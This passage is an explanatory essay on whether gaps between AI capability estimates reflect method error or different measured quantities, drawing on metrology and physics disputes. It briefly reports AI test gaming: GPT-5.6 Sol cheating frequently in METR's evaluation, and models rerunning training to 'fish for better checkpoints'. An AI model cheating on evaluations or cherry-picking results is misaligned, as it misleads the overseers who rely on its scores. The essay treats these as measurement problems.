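# Deciding whether divergent AI capability estimates reflect method error or distinct quantities

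## What does it mean for two estimates of an AI capability to disagree?

An AI capability estimate is a number for how well an AI system can do some kind of work, such as the share of programming problems it solves or the length of task it can finish alone. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all produce these estimates. Two estimates with the same name often differ, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Someone may have measured badly, or they may all have measured different things accurately. Metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for distinguishing these possibilities, and most of them apply to AI.

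Two publications from the autumn of 2026 about the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better ones, make a good starting case. OpenAI published the first, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. It covers the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out work of many steps by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks these agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

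About six weeks earlier, the research group Epoch AI had concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Their results were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain over a strong baseline, while Fable 5 made no improvement.

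### What each number is a number of

OpenAI's figure of 46% and Epoch AI's figure of at most 15% could both be exactly right about the same model on the same day, because they have different measurands. A measurand is the quantity that a measurement is defined to determine. OpenAI's is roughly the share of two-to-four-hour tasks, timed by how long a person would have taken, that its researchers handed to agents in October and the agents finished without human intervention. Epoch AI's is the improvement from an agent's own technique as a share of the improvement from the human technique, when the agent has a fixed allowance of computing and no internet access. Subtracting 15 from 46 therefore doesn't give a meaningful quantity.

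The claims that the two organisations base on their figures are also compatible. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Epoch AI's agents had no such direction and had to find the idea as well as test it.

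Any single figure can also miss its measurand through random or systematic error. Random error changes unpredictably between repetitions, so averaging reduces it. Systematic error stays the same or varies predictably, so averaging doesn't remove it. Selecting results can turn random error into systematic error, as happened in Epoch AI's test. Two training runs with the same method end in slightly different scores, so keeping only the best run overstates the method's performance every time. Both models, making little headway, reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method several chances to look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Owen and Bye excluded these gains.

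OpenAI's figures are a less clear case. For the success rates in its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcome of each task and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. (The November figures use an updated method, which may treat such tasks differently.) If agents fail more often on the excluded tasks, the published rate would be higher than the rate over all the tasks researchers delegate, and adding more data would not remove the difference. Whether that difference is a systematic error depends only on how the measurand is defined. It is an error if the measurand is success over all delegated tasks, but not if it is success over tasks with a checkable outcome.

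Evaluators usually express how far off a result might reasonably be as a standard uncertainty (the typical size of the error) or an interval. Definitional uncertainty is the spread of values that remains possible because nobody has defined the measurand in enough detail. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is a small example, because "share of the gain" can describe both 35% and 15%. Its technique achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training down. The figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye compared scores at similar elapsed times and counted only the part of the method that was in scope.

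The spread is far wider for "the ability to automate AI research". Epoch AI's taxonomy of the field has six categories and more than sixty tasks. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves models. An even mix of these two jobs would give an overall rate of 52%, while nine monitoring jobs for every coding job would give 74% with the same agents. This is why OpenAI cautioned that its rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate a change in capability, because its researchers may have changed what they hand over.

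### The parts of an AI test

A score describes a whole test setup, and the model is only one part of it. The evaluator starts by choosing a model version, and a model can have more than one. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its steps and submits its answer. The evaluator then chooses the tasks, sets a budget of time, money or computing, and decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can on the test. A grader, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer counts as a success. Finally, an analysis turns the successes and failures into a single number.

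One widely quoted number of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time (or at some other stated rate). METR estimates it from the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test has few very long tasks and the model was close to the limit of what the test can measure.

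METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that changing only the scoring rule can greatly change an estimate made from the same attempts. The model cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model the group had evaluated. METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure. The trade publication R&D World reports that this rule gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. The two rules may also measure different quantities. The first roughly measures how long a task the model completes honestly, and the second how long a task it could complete if it never cheated.

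### Four explanations of a gap

Two estimates may differ only by chance. A model that can solve 60% of a large family of problems will not solve exactly 60% of every sample from it, and it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The evaluators may also have tested different systems under one name. For this purpose, GPT-5.6 Sol in an elaborate scaffold with a large budget is a different system from GPT-5.6 Sol in a bare scaffold with a small budget, so different capability estimates for the two do not disagree.

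A method error is a fault in a procedure, its execution or its analysis that moves the result away from the value of the measurand. For example, the answer key may contain mistakes, the grader may accept an agent's report of success without checking it, or the scaffold may crash and the software may record a failure. A reasonable working test is whether the evaluators, if they knew about the problem, would want to fix it given their own definition of the measurand.

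Two estimates of distinct quantities can differ without either being wrong. Quantities are distinct if they can take different values in the same system even when everyone measures both without error, like the mass and volume of a rock. Research automation has many such quantities. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's figures with two others. Anthropic calculates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. METR found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4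 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

People quote a share of work, a rate of improvement and a ratio of working times as evidence of how far AI has automated AI research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to treating these as interchangeable. He distinguishes delegating tasks from automating them, automating tasks from automating a whole process, and automating a process from making faster progress.

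A test can come to measure a different quantity even when its procedure doesn't change. By the time Epoch AI gave its task to newer models, they had probably seen the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reimplementing that technique. The task had measured discovery for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mostly measured recall and execution for GPT-6 Astra. Plotting both scores on one axis would hide this change.

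How evaluators should respond to a gap between two estimates depends on its cause. If the gap is due to chance, they can collect more data and average the results. If it comes from a method error, someone should correct or withdraw a result. If the estimates measure different quantities, both results stand, but their average is meaningless and they need different names.

People explain the same gap in opposite ways. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons that analysts had derived from METR's data and a general capability index with the lengths of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long. The title implies that the charts are in error. But Naam also observes that work inside the companies is far messier than the benchmarks, which is at least as good a reason to think that the estimates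 measure two different quantities, success on tidy tasks and success on messy ones. If so, the benchmark charts could be accurate measurements of the first and still be poor forecasts of office work.

### The compatibility check

Before anyone argues about the cause of a gap, it makes sense to ask whether chance could have produced it. Metrologists have a standard check. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry gives it in its glossary under IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results*: two results for a specified measurand are compatible if the difference between them is smaller than some chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that difference. In symbols, results x₁ and x₂ are compatible if

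|x₁ − x₂| < k · u(d), where u(d)² = u₁² + u₂² − 2r·u₁·u₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the two results, r is the correlation between their errors, and k is the chosen multiple, often 2.

Take an invented example. Two evaluators test what they both call the same model on 500 items each. One scores it at 62% and the other at 55%. If each evaluator drew items independently, the standard errors are about 2.2 percentage points apiece, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. The seven-point gap is then about 2.25 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in forty. (The 95% intervals, 58 to 66 and 51 to 59, overlap slightly, which is why looking for overlap is a poor substitute for the check.)

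Now suppose that both evaluators used the same 500 items and that their item-by-item results have a correlation of 0.8. An unusually hard set of items would lower both scores, so the luck of which items were chosen mostly cancels out of the difference. The standard error of the difference drops to about 1.4 points, and the same gap is now about 5 standard errors. Both evaluators record a success on 267 items and a failure on 182. On the remaining 51, only the first evaluator records a success on 43, and only the second does on 8. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

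With chance ruled out, at least three explanations remain. The second evaluator may have tested a later version of the model, or used a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Or the first evaluator may have let the model try each item several times and kept the best answer, so that one score measures what the model can solve within several tries and the other measures what it solves on the first. Each of these explanations could produce exactly the split of 43 to 8. More data of the same sort would not help distinguish them. With 2,000 items instead of 500, the gap would grow from 5 standard errors to 10, and all three explanations would fit as well as before.

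The verdict also depends on which sources of error the evaluators include in their uncertainties. The standard errors above cover only the chance selection of items. If each evaluator added an independent allowance of three points for possible grading mistakes, the uncertainty of the difference would rise to about 4.5 points, and the two scores would count as compatible. IUPAC's entry covers this problem when it lists a wrongly assessed uncertainty as one way for a measurement to be incorrect. Compatibility is also weak evidence that two scores measure the same quantity. With 100 independent items each, a gap of seven points is about one standard error, so scores for two quite different quantities would pass as compatible.

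The glossary's use of the check is somewhat circular. It describes compatibility as the criterion for deciding whether two results refer to the same measurand, but it defines compatibility only for results for a measurand already specified. Running the check on 62% and 55% therefore assumes that both evaluators were trying to measure the same quantity. If the check fails, at least one assumption is false. It could be this one, or the assumption that the stated uncertainties are right, or that both procedures are sound. The philosopher of science Eran Tal has argued that evidence alone cannot determine which.

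## Can evidence show whether two methods measure the same quantity?

Tal's argument is easiest to follow with thermometers. Suppose someone fills three glass tubes with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at 0 for melting ice and 100 for boiling water, and divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal degrees. The thermometers agree at both marks and disagree everywhere in between. Lecture notes from NYU on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry give these readings:

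| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When a mercury thermometer reads 50, a water thermometer reads 26. Chance does not explain the difference, because repeating the comparison would give much the same readings. At least one of the thermometers may be inaccurate, or they may measure different quantities, since how far water has expanded need not be the same thing as how hot it is.

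Tal argues that no comparison of results can decide between these explanations by itself:

1. When two procedures disagree by more than chance allows, either at least one result is inaccurate or the procedures measure different quantities.
2. Anyone who looks for systematic error by comparing two procedures has to assume that they measure the same quantity.
3. Anyone who tests whether two procedures measure the same quantity, by checking whether their results agree, has to have dealt with systematic error already.
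4. So the comparison alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Tal calls the assumption that two procedures measure the same quantity the "common quantity assumption". Without it, a difference between two results is no more a sign of error than the difference between a rock's mass and its volume. Even with it, a disagreement between mercury and water thermometers shows only that at least one is wrong, and both might need correcting by unknown amounts.

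Systematic error has to be dealt with first because sound instruments often give different raw readings. A steel ruler expands on a hot day, for instance, so a careful user corrects for temperature before comparing its readings with anything else. The test of agreement applies to results, which are corrected readings with stated uncertainties. But to work out a correction by comparison, the user needs another instrument that measures the same quantity, and whether it does is the point in doubt. A third instrument doesn't help, because someone has to calibrate that one too. *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) quotes Tal's conclusion that this leads to "an infinite regress".

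A little algebra shows the same thing. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true values of whatever two procedures measure, and b₁ and b₂ their systematic errors. Once averaging has removed the random error, the gap between the results is

x₁ − x₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

When two evaluators score a model at 62% and 55%, the seven-point gap could come entirely from a difference in the quantities they measure, entirely from error, or from ten points of one offset by three points of the other. Testing twenty more models would add twenty known gaps but forty unknowns, because each model has its own difference in quantity and difference in error. An evaluator could reduce the unknowns by assuming that each grader has the same bias for every model, so that any change in the gap between models must come from the quantities. That assumption may be sensible, but it is about how the graders work, and the scores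 alone do not establish it.

An evaluator can also find a fault without a second procedure, for example by noticing a wrong answer in the answer key. This is good evidence, and Tal's argument does not exclude it. But to call the wrong answer a fault, the evaluator has to know what the test was for and how the key affects the score.

"The same quantity" is also ambiguous. Jalloh gives the example of an oral thermometer and an infrared one pointed at the forehead. Both measure temperature, so in one sense they measure the same quantity. But if the infrared thermometer responds to the skin and the oral one to the inside of the body, they measure different temperatures. Similarly, in many disputes over AI scores, both scores are success rates, but on different tasks.

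### Settling the question by definition

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations used to measure it. Under this view, called operationalism, different methods always measure different quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of length, which would be one quantity when measured with a ruler ("length-1") and another when measured by timing light pulses ("length-2"). Temperature measured with a mercury thermometer and temperature measured with a water thermometer would also be two quantities, and a gap between the results of different procedures would never be an error.

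The drawback of letting a procedure define the quantity it measures is that the procedure can then never be wrong. Jalloh points out that it would then be true by definition that a barometer measures atmospheric pressure. In an AI test, a scaffold that crashes on a tenth of the tasks would perfectly measure success with that scaffold, and fixing the crashes would create a new quantity rather than remove an error.

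Operationalists also have trouble extending a measurement to new ranges. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so anyone measuring lower temperatures has to use another instrument and maintain that it measures the same thing. Bridgman allowed one name for two quantities if the results agree within experimental error, but below −39 °C there are no mercury readings to compare. He later softened his view, holding that operations are necessary for meaning but not sufficient. His advice to check by experiment whenever a concept is extended to a new domain still seems sound, and it applies when evaluators extend time horizons from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days.

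Conventionalists hold that a measurement can be wrong, but only relative to a standard that people choose. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly with temperature until people choose a standard fluid. In the middle row of the table, the water thermometer reads 24 degrees lower than the mercury one. The error is in the water thermometer if mercury is the standard, and in the mercury thermometer if water is. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about length. An undetectable force might stretch every object equally as it moves, so he treated "a measuring rod keeps its length when moved" as a rule for using the word "length", neither true nor false.

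Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that scientists' choices of standard have been neither arbitrary nor fixed. In the mid-nineteenth century, they based the temperature scale on the expansion of air after detailed experiments on how reproducible the results were with different fluids. They also replace standards with ones they consider more accurate, which would make little sense if accuracy were only agreement with the current convention. If AI evaluators agreed that one benchmark defines coding ability, any gap between it and another benchmark would count as an error in the other, but the agreement wouldn't show which score better predicts useful work.

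Realists hold that whether two methods measure the same quantity is a fact to be discovered. Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's 2005 definition of validity, for example, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Realism can explain error as the difference between a result and a value that nobody chose. It also offers a natural explanation for why independent methods so often agree.

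The definition is harder to apply. To check that changes in temperature cause the changes in a column of water, an experimenter has to know when and by how much the temperature changed, which requires a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic (law-related) measurement. An experimenter can test the law that connects a quantity to its indicator only if they already have values for the quantity. A realist can say that the dispute between 62% and 55% has a right answer, but the definition gives no procedure for finding it.

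### Judging whole models of the procedures

Tal accepts that the assumptions depend on each other and thinks scientists judge them together. In his account, as Jalloh presents it, a successful calibration meets three conditions: scientists model both procedures as measuring the same quantity, they correct the results for the systematic errors in those models, and the corrected results agree within the stated limits. None of these conditions is justified independently of the other two.

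A model here is a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings produce a reading. Scientists use it to turn readings into results and to predict how the readings will change under new conditions. Two procedures measure the same kind of quantity, "relative to those models and the background theory", if scientists can consistently describe both with a parameter that has roughly the same lawful relations to other parameters. For example, Newton's second law relates force to mass and acceleration, so if the model of a supposed force meter cannot include the mass of the body being accelerated, the meter is not measuring force.

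Tal's view also gives scientists a reason to look for an error before they declare a second quantity. He describes the assumption of a common quantity as part of an ideal, which is to "keep quantity concepts unified and background theories simple". Splitting a quantity in two complicates every law in which it appears. (AI evaluators have few such laws to protect, so this reason has less force for them.)

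Atomic clocks are an example, and *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) summarises Tal's study of them. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero, which no real clock can reach. In a clock at room temperature, thermal radiation from the surroundings lowers the atom's frequency by about 1.7 parts in 10¹⁴, or roughly half a second in a million years. The shift grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature.

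Imagine two otherwise perfect caesium clocks, one at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) and one at 80 kelvin. Temperature shifts the frequency of caesium, and the shift is about two hundred times smaller in the cold clock, so the clocks slowly drift apart. We could say that the warm clock is in error, or that each clock correctly measures a distinct quantity, the frequency of caesium at its own temperature. The 1967 definition of the second allowed both interpretations because it did not mention temperature. In 1997 the international committee responsible for units specified absolute zero, which made the shift an error in both clocks that physicists remove by calculation. If the committee had specified 300 kelvin, the cold clock would have needed the large correction instead.

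The committee's decision was partly a convention, but physicists can test the model behind the correction. According to the model, warming a clock from 300 to 310 kelvin should increase the shift by 14%, and clocks at different temperatures should agree once physicists have corrected them. If either prediction failed, that would be evidence against the model. Physicists could have avoided the correction by keeping a different second for each temperature, but then every law that contains time would have had to specify a temperature.

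The correction was also uncertain. Physics World reported that different groups' estimates of the shift varied by about 10%, when the best caesium clocks were accurate to one part in 10¹⁵. A tenth of the shift is nearly two parts in 10¹⁵, so uncertainty in the calculated correction mattered as much as the quality of the clocks.

The calculation of world time is more circular. Timekeepers take a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to the clocks that have agreed best with earlier averages. A sceptic might object that this rewards agreement rather than accuracy. According to Isaac, Tal replies that the resulting stability is real empirical knowledge, but primarily about how the instruments behave. Isaac adds that computing world time may be a way of coordinating activities rather than a measurement.

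### Correcting the concept and the instrument in turn

Chang traces the same mutual dependence over time. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that fluids rise and fall roughly in step with these sensations. They built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. They had reason to trust a thermoscope only because it mostly agreed with their sensations, but once they trusted it, they used it to correct them. A cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite, and people came to accept that touch had misled them. Thermometers with numerical scales later refined the thermoscope's comparisons in a similar way.

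Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from what people already accept and revises some of it, so they can begin with imperfect instruments and improve them along with the concept of temperature. It is less clear how far this extends beyond physics. Tal doubts that it would work for questionnaires about well-being, where what should be measured also depends on ethical considerations that vary with the context.

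A system of mutually supporting beliefs can still be wrong as a whole. Isaac replies that agreement is hard to get when the methods rest on different theories. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin found the number of particles in a mole of a substance from the random motion of small grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan reached a similar number from the charge of the electron, which he measured with drops of oil. Millikan treated the random motion that Perrin used as evidence as only noise. Both men assumed that matter consists of particles, but neither assumed the number, so Isaac takes their agreement as evidence of something stable in the world.

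Two unrelated methods would rarely produce the same number by luck, so agreement between them is persuasive evidence that they measure the same quantity. A gap between their estimates is harder to interpret, because it can easily result from an error in either method or from the methods measuring different quantities.

Jalloh proposes comparing dimensions, a check that doesn't depend on the details of either instrument. Quantities in physics have dimensions built from mass (M), length (L) and time (T), and two procedures can measure the same quantity only if their results have the same dimensions. Pressure is force per unit area, with dimensions M/(LT²). A mercury column gives pressure as height times density times gravitational acceleration, which is L × M/L³ × L/T², or M/(LT²) again. Matching dimensions don't prove that two quantities are the same, since energy and torque have the same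 dimensions but are different quantities.

In AI, this dimensional check works only in easy cases, such as distinguishing a time horizon in hours from a success rate. It cannot distinguish two success rates, because both are pure numbers whatever the tasks. Jalloh accepts that sciences without a system of dimensions will need other support for the common quantity assumption.

### Quantities without exact boundaries

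The argument so far rests on the assumption that each procedure measures a definite quantity. The philosopher Paul Teller denies this in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*. He argues that terms such as "the temperature of the water in this glass" do not pick out one exact quantity, because the world is too complicated for our descriptions to do so. One of his examples is the speed of sound in the air in the Sydney Opera House at a given moment. This description does not specify whether the vestibule counts, whether the doors are open, or whether there is an audience, and the speed also varies with temperature from one part of the hall to another. Adding detail narrows the range of possible answers but never reduces it to a single value. The problem extends even to the definition of the second, which describes an atom in a condition that no real atom is ever in.

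If Teller is right, the question of whether two methods measure the same quantity may, strictly speaking, have no answer. Bas van Fraassen gives what is probably the best reply in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*. He says that quantity terms refer to elements of theoretical models, which can be perfectly definite, and that scientists can check whether results agree at any level of precision. His example is measuring the flow of air into a car engine with two types of sensor, one using a hot wire and the other a small moving vane. Neither gives an exact value, but engineers can easily judge whether the signals are consistent because a model of the gas connects them. Teller still accepts talk of accuracy, as long as everyone treats it as an idealisation.

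Whether two methods really disagree depends in practice on how the gap between their results compares with the vagueness of the quantity. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second at 20 °C and gains about 0.6 metres per second with each degree, so if the temperature in the hall varies by three degrees, the speed is uncertain by about half a percent. Two methods that differ by 5% therefore really disagree, wherever one draws the boundary of the hall. "The ability to automate AI research" is much vaguer. OpenAI's success rates vary so widely between kinds of job that a gap of thirty points between two estimates could come entirely from different readings of the phrase.

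### What evidence can still do

Tal's argument implies that comparison alone can't prove whether two methods measure the same quantity, but evidence can still make one explanation much harder to defend than the other. For example, water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so it has the same volume at about 1 °C and about 7 °C, as measured by other thermometers. Someone who still held that water is the true thermometric fluid would have to say that two bodies at these temperatures are equally hot, even though heat flows from one to the other when they touch. No reading could rule this out, but it would require new laws of heat, while treating the expansion of water as a separate quantity from temperature requires almost no new assumptions.

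AI evaluators can weigh the drawbacks of each explanation in the same way. Suppose an auditor finds that the evaluator who reported 55% used a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, and that repairing the grader raises the score to 62%. Someone could still say that the old grader accurately measured a different quantity, the ability to give correct answers in the expected format. A company whose software reads only that format might well want to know that score. But if the evaluator set out to measure how many problems the model can solve, this defence overrides the evaluator's own definition of what was being measured.

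If the gap remains after the evaluators have repaired the grader, matched the model versions and allowed the same number of attempts, a method error could still be the cause, but it would have to be one that nobody has found. That becomes less plausible with each repair that fails to close the gap. A diagnostic is useful to the extent that its different possible results would count against different explanations.

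## How have physicists told a faulty method from a second quantity?

Several long disputes over the constants of nature have turned on this choice. Because comparing results cannot settle it alone, physicists have relied mainly on four diagnostics:

- Change one factor in the measurement and keep everything else the same.
- Have another team repeat the measurement on the same target.
- Work out where a suspected cause would make the gap larger, and look there.
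- Examine the model that turns each method's readings into a result, and look for an assumption that may be false.

Disputes over the proton's radius, Newton's constant, the Hubble constant and the neutron's lifetime illustrate them in that order.

### Changing one particle

The proton has no sharp edge, so physicists define its charge radius by how its pull on a charged particle differs from that of a point charge. In a hydrogen atom, the electron spends a tiny part of its time inside the proton, where the pull is weaker, and this slightly shifts some of the atom's energy levels. Physicists measure these levels with lasers and calculate the radius from them.

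In 2010 Randolf Pohl and colleagues replaced the electron in hydrogen with a muon, a particle with the same charge and about 200 times the mass. A muon orbits about 200 times closer to the proton, so the proton's size affects its energy about 8 million times as much. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (Miller, 2026) gives the radius they measured as 0.8418 femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres). The accepted value from ordinary hydrogen was 0.8758 ± 0.0077. The gap was only 4%, but it was more than four times the stated uncertainty.

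One possible explanation was a new force that acts differently on muons and electrons. The two radii would then have been distinct quantities, each combining the proton's size with the force's effect on one kind of particle. Theorists took this seriously, partly because the muon's magnetism also seemed to differ from prediction and the same new particles might explain both.

Better measurements of the proton's radius in ordinary hydrogen should have stayed near 0.876 femtometres if a new force caused the discrepancy, but moved towards the muonic value if the old measurements were wrong. They moved towards the muonic value. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl et al., February 2026) reported 0.8406 ± 0.0015 from ordinary hydrogen, close to the 0.8409 ± 0.0004 that the later, more precise muonic measurement had given. The discrepancy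 in the muon's magnetism has also disappeared, and nobody has found the proposed particles.

Nobody has found the original fault either. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Experiments with hydrogen confirm fundamental quantum theory* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier discrepancy remains unexplained. Miller offers at least a partial explanation. The energy levels of ordinary hydrogen depend on the radius and another constant, so physicists must measure at least two transitions between levels to calculate the radius. Most of the old results shared one very precise transition, but the calculation of the 0.0077 uncertainty treated fifteen results as independent. The three results that did not need the other constant gave 0.868 ± 0.022, only a little more than one standard uncertainty from the muonic value.

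Switching from electrons to muons also meant changing the lasers, the laboratories and much of the analysis. An experiment called MUSE comes closer to changing only the particle. It scatters muons and electrons off protons in the same apparatus at the same time, and it finished its main data-taking in December 2025. Miller thinks a small difference between the particles is still possible, and would be easier to fit into a new theory than the original 4% difference.

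### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Newton's constant, G, sets the strength of gravity. Most laboratories measure it with a torsion balance. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) built one near Paris in which four metal cylinders on a carousel attract four smaller ones on a disk hanging from a thin metal strip. Physicists can calculate G from how far the strip twists or from the voltage needed to hold the disk still.

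BIPM's values for G were unusually high. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) lists 6.67559 from 2001 and 6.67554 from 2014, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². BIPM rebuilt the balance between the two measurements. The twist and voltage methods had also given compatible values in 2001, according to Physics Today's *Another close look at “big G”* (2013). So neither a second method nor a second run revealed a fault. But one institute did all of this work, and a mistake in, say, measuring the masses' positions would have affected every result.

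A new team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought the balance from France to Maryland, made some modifications and spent ten years repeating the experiment. The lead physicist, Stephan Schlamminger, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed that number in an envelope. Schlamminger opened the envelope in July 2024.

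Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the published result as 6.67387 ± 0.00038. That is about 0.025% below BIPM's value, or roughly four times the standard uncertainty of the difference. (The abstract on NIST's website, by Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, has a still lower value, 6.67366 ± 0.00020.)

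If NIST had reproduced the French value, physicists would have suspected something built into the balance. It didn't, so at least part of the cause must be something that changed between the laboratories, such as the surroundings, the modifications or how the teams took their measurements. The teams are very unlikely to have measured two different quantities, because both measured the attraction between similar masses in the same arrangement. If there was no error, gravity itself must have differed between the two experiments. In the Science News article *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, the physicist Michael Ross says that real variation in G would break physics.

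The rerun shows that at least one laboratory made an error, but not which laboratory or what the error was. Schlamminger's team found an effect that nobody had described before, in which a slight temperature difference makes the little gas left in the vacuum chamber twist the balance. He told The Debrief, for *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that this probably doesn't account for the whole gap, though he knows little about the temperatures and pressures in the French laboratory. Errors in measuring length are another possible cause. According to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026), misjudging a distance by one micrometre can shift G by more than a dozen parts per million. At that rate, explaining the gap of 250 parts per million would take an error of up to twenty micrometres.

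### Looking where the error should grow

The Hubble constant is the universe's present expansion rate. Astronomers measure it from the speeds and distances of galaxies. To find the distances, they use Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period shows their true brightness, to calibrate exploding stars visible much farther away. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026), a review of this work, gives 73.5 ± 0.9 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). Observations of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, imply a value of about 67. *Crowded No More* (2023) puts the gap at more than five standard uncertainties.

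The most obvious possible source of error was crowding. In images of a distant galaxy, a telescope cannot fully separate a Cepheid from neighbouring stars. Their light makes the Cepheid look brighter and therefore closer, and distances that are too short give a Hubble constant that is too high. Astronomers already estimated this effect by adding artificial stars to Hubble Space Telescope images and checking what brightness their software measured, but their correction might have been too small.

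When a similar galaxy is twice as far away, four times as many of its stars fall within each patch of the image, so any uncorrected crowding error should grow with distance. The James Webb Space Telescope's much sharper infrared images made it possible to check this. Riess and colleagues (2024), in *JWST Observations Reject Unrecognized Crowding of Cepheid Photometry*, remeasured more than 1,000 Cepheids in one nearby galaxy and five more distant ones. Lowering the expansion rate from 73 to 67 would require true distances about 9% longer than those measured with the Hubble telescope, a difference of nearly 0.2 magnitudes on astronomers' logarithmic scale. The average difference between the telescopes was −0.01 ± 0.03 magnitudes. They rejected a crowding error that grows with distance at 8.2 standard uncertainties.

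Crowding should also make a Cepheid's brightness appear to vary less, because neighbouring stars add steady light. *The Perfect Host* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which the known crowding fully accounted for the reduced variation. It also reports that distances from three other kinds of star agree with the Cepheids to about 1%, and concludes that measurement error is an "increasingly untenable" explanation of the whole gap. That conclusion is broader than the crowding test supports. For example, all four kinds of star are calibrated using the same nearby galaxy, so an error in its distance would affect them all and leave their agreement intact.

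The same reasoning works within one laboratory. NIST ran its balance in two ways and got slightly different torques (twisting forces). *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) considers whether the cause was a constant stray torque or an error proportional to the torque. Gravity exerted more than twice as much torque on NIST's copper masses as on its sapphire ones, so a proportional error should shift G by the same percentage for both materials, while a constant torque should shift it by more than twice as much for sapphire. The two results differ by about 57 parts per million for copper and 150 for sapphire, so a constant torque fits much better. This narrows the search for a cause but doesn't identify one.

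### Examining the model behind each result

Cosmologists get the lower value of the Hubble constant, 67, by fitting a model of the universe's contents to the microwave background and calculating how fast such a universe should be expanding today. If the model leaves something out, the result can be wrong even if every observation is perfect. This would be a method error if the measurand is the present expansion rate, because the fault is in the analysis. But 67 would still be a correct value for a different quantity, the expansion rate that the model predicts.

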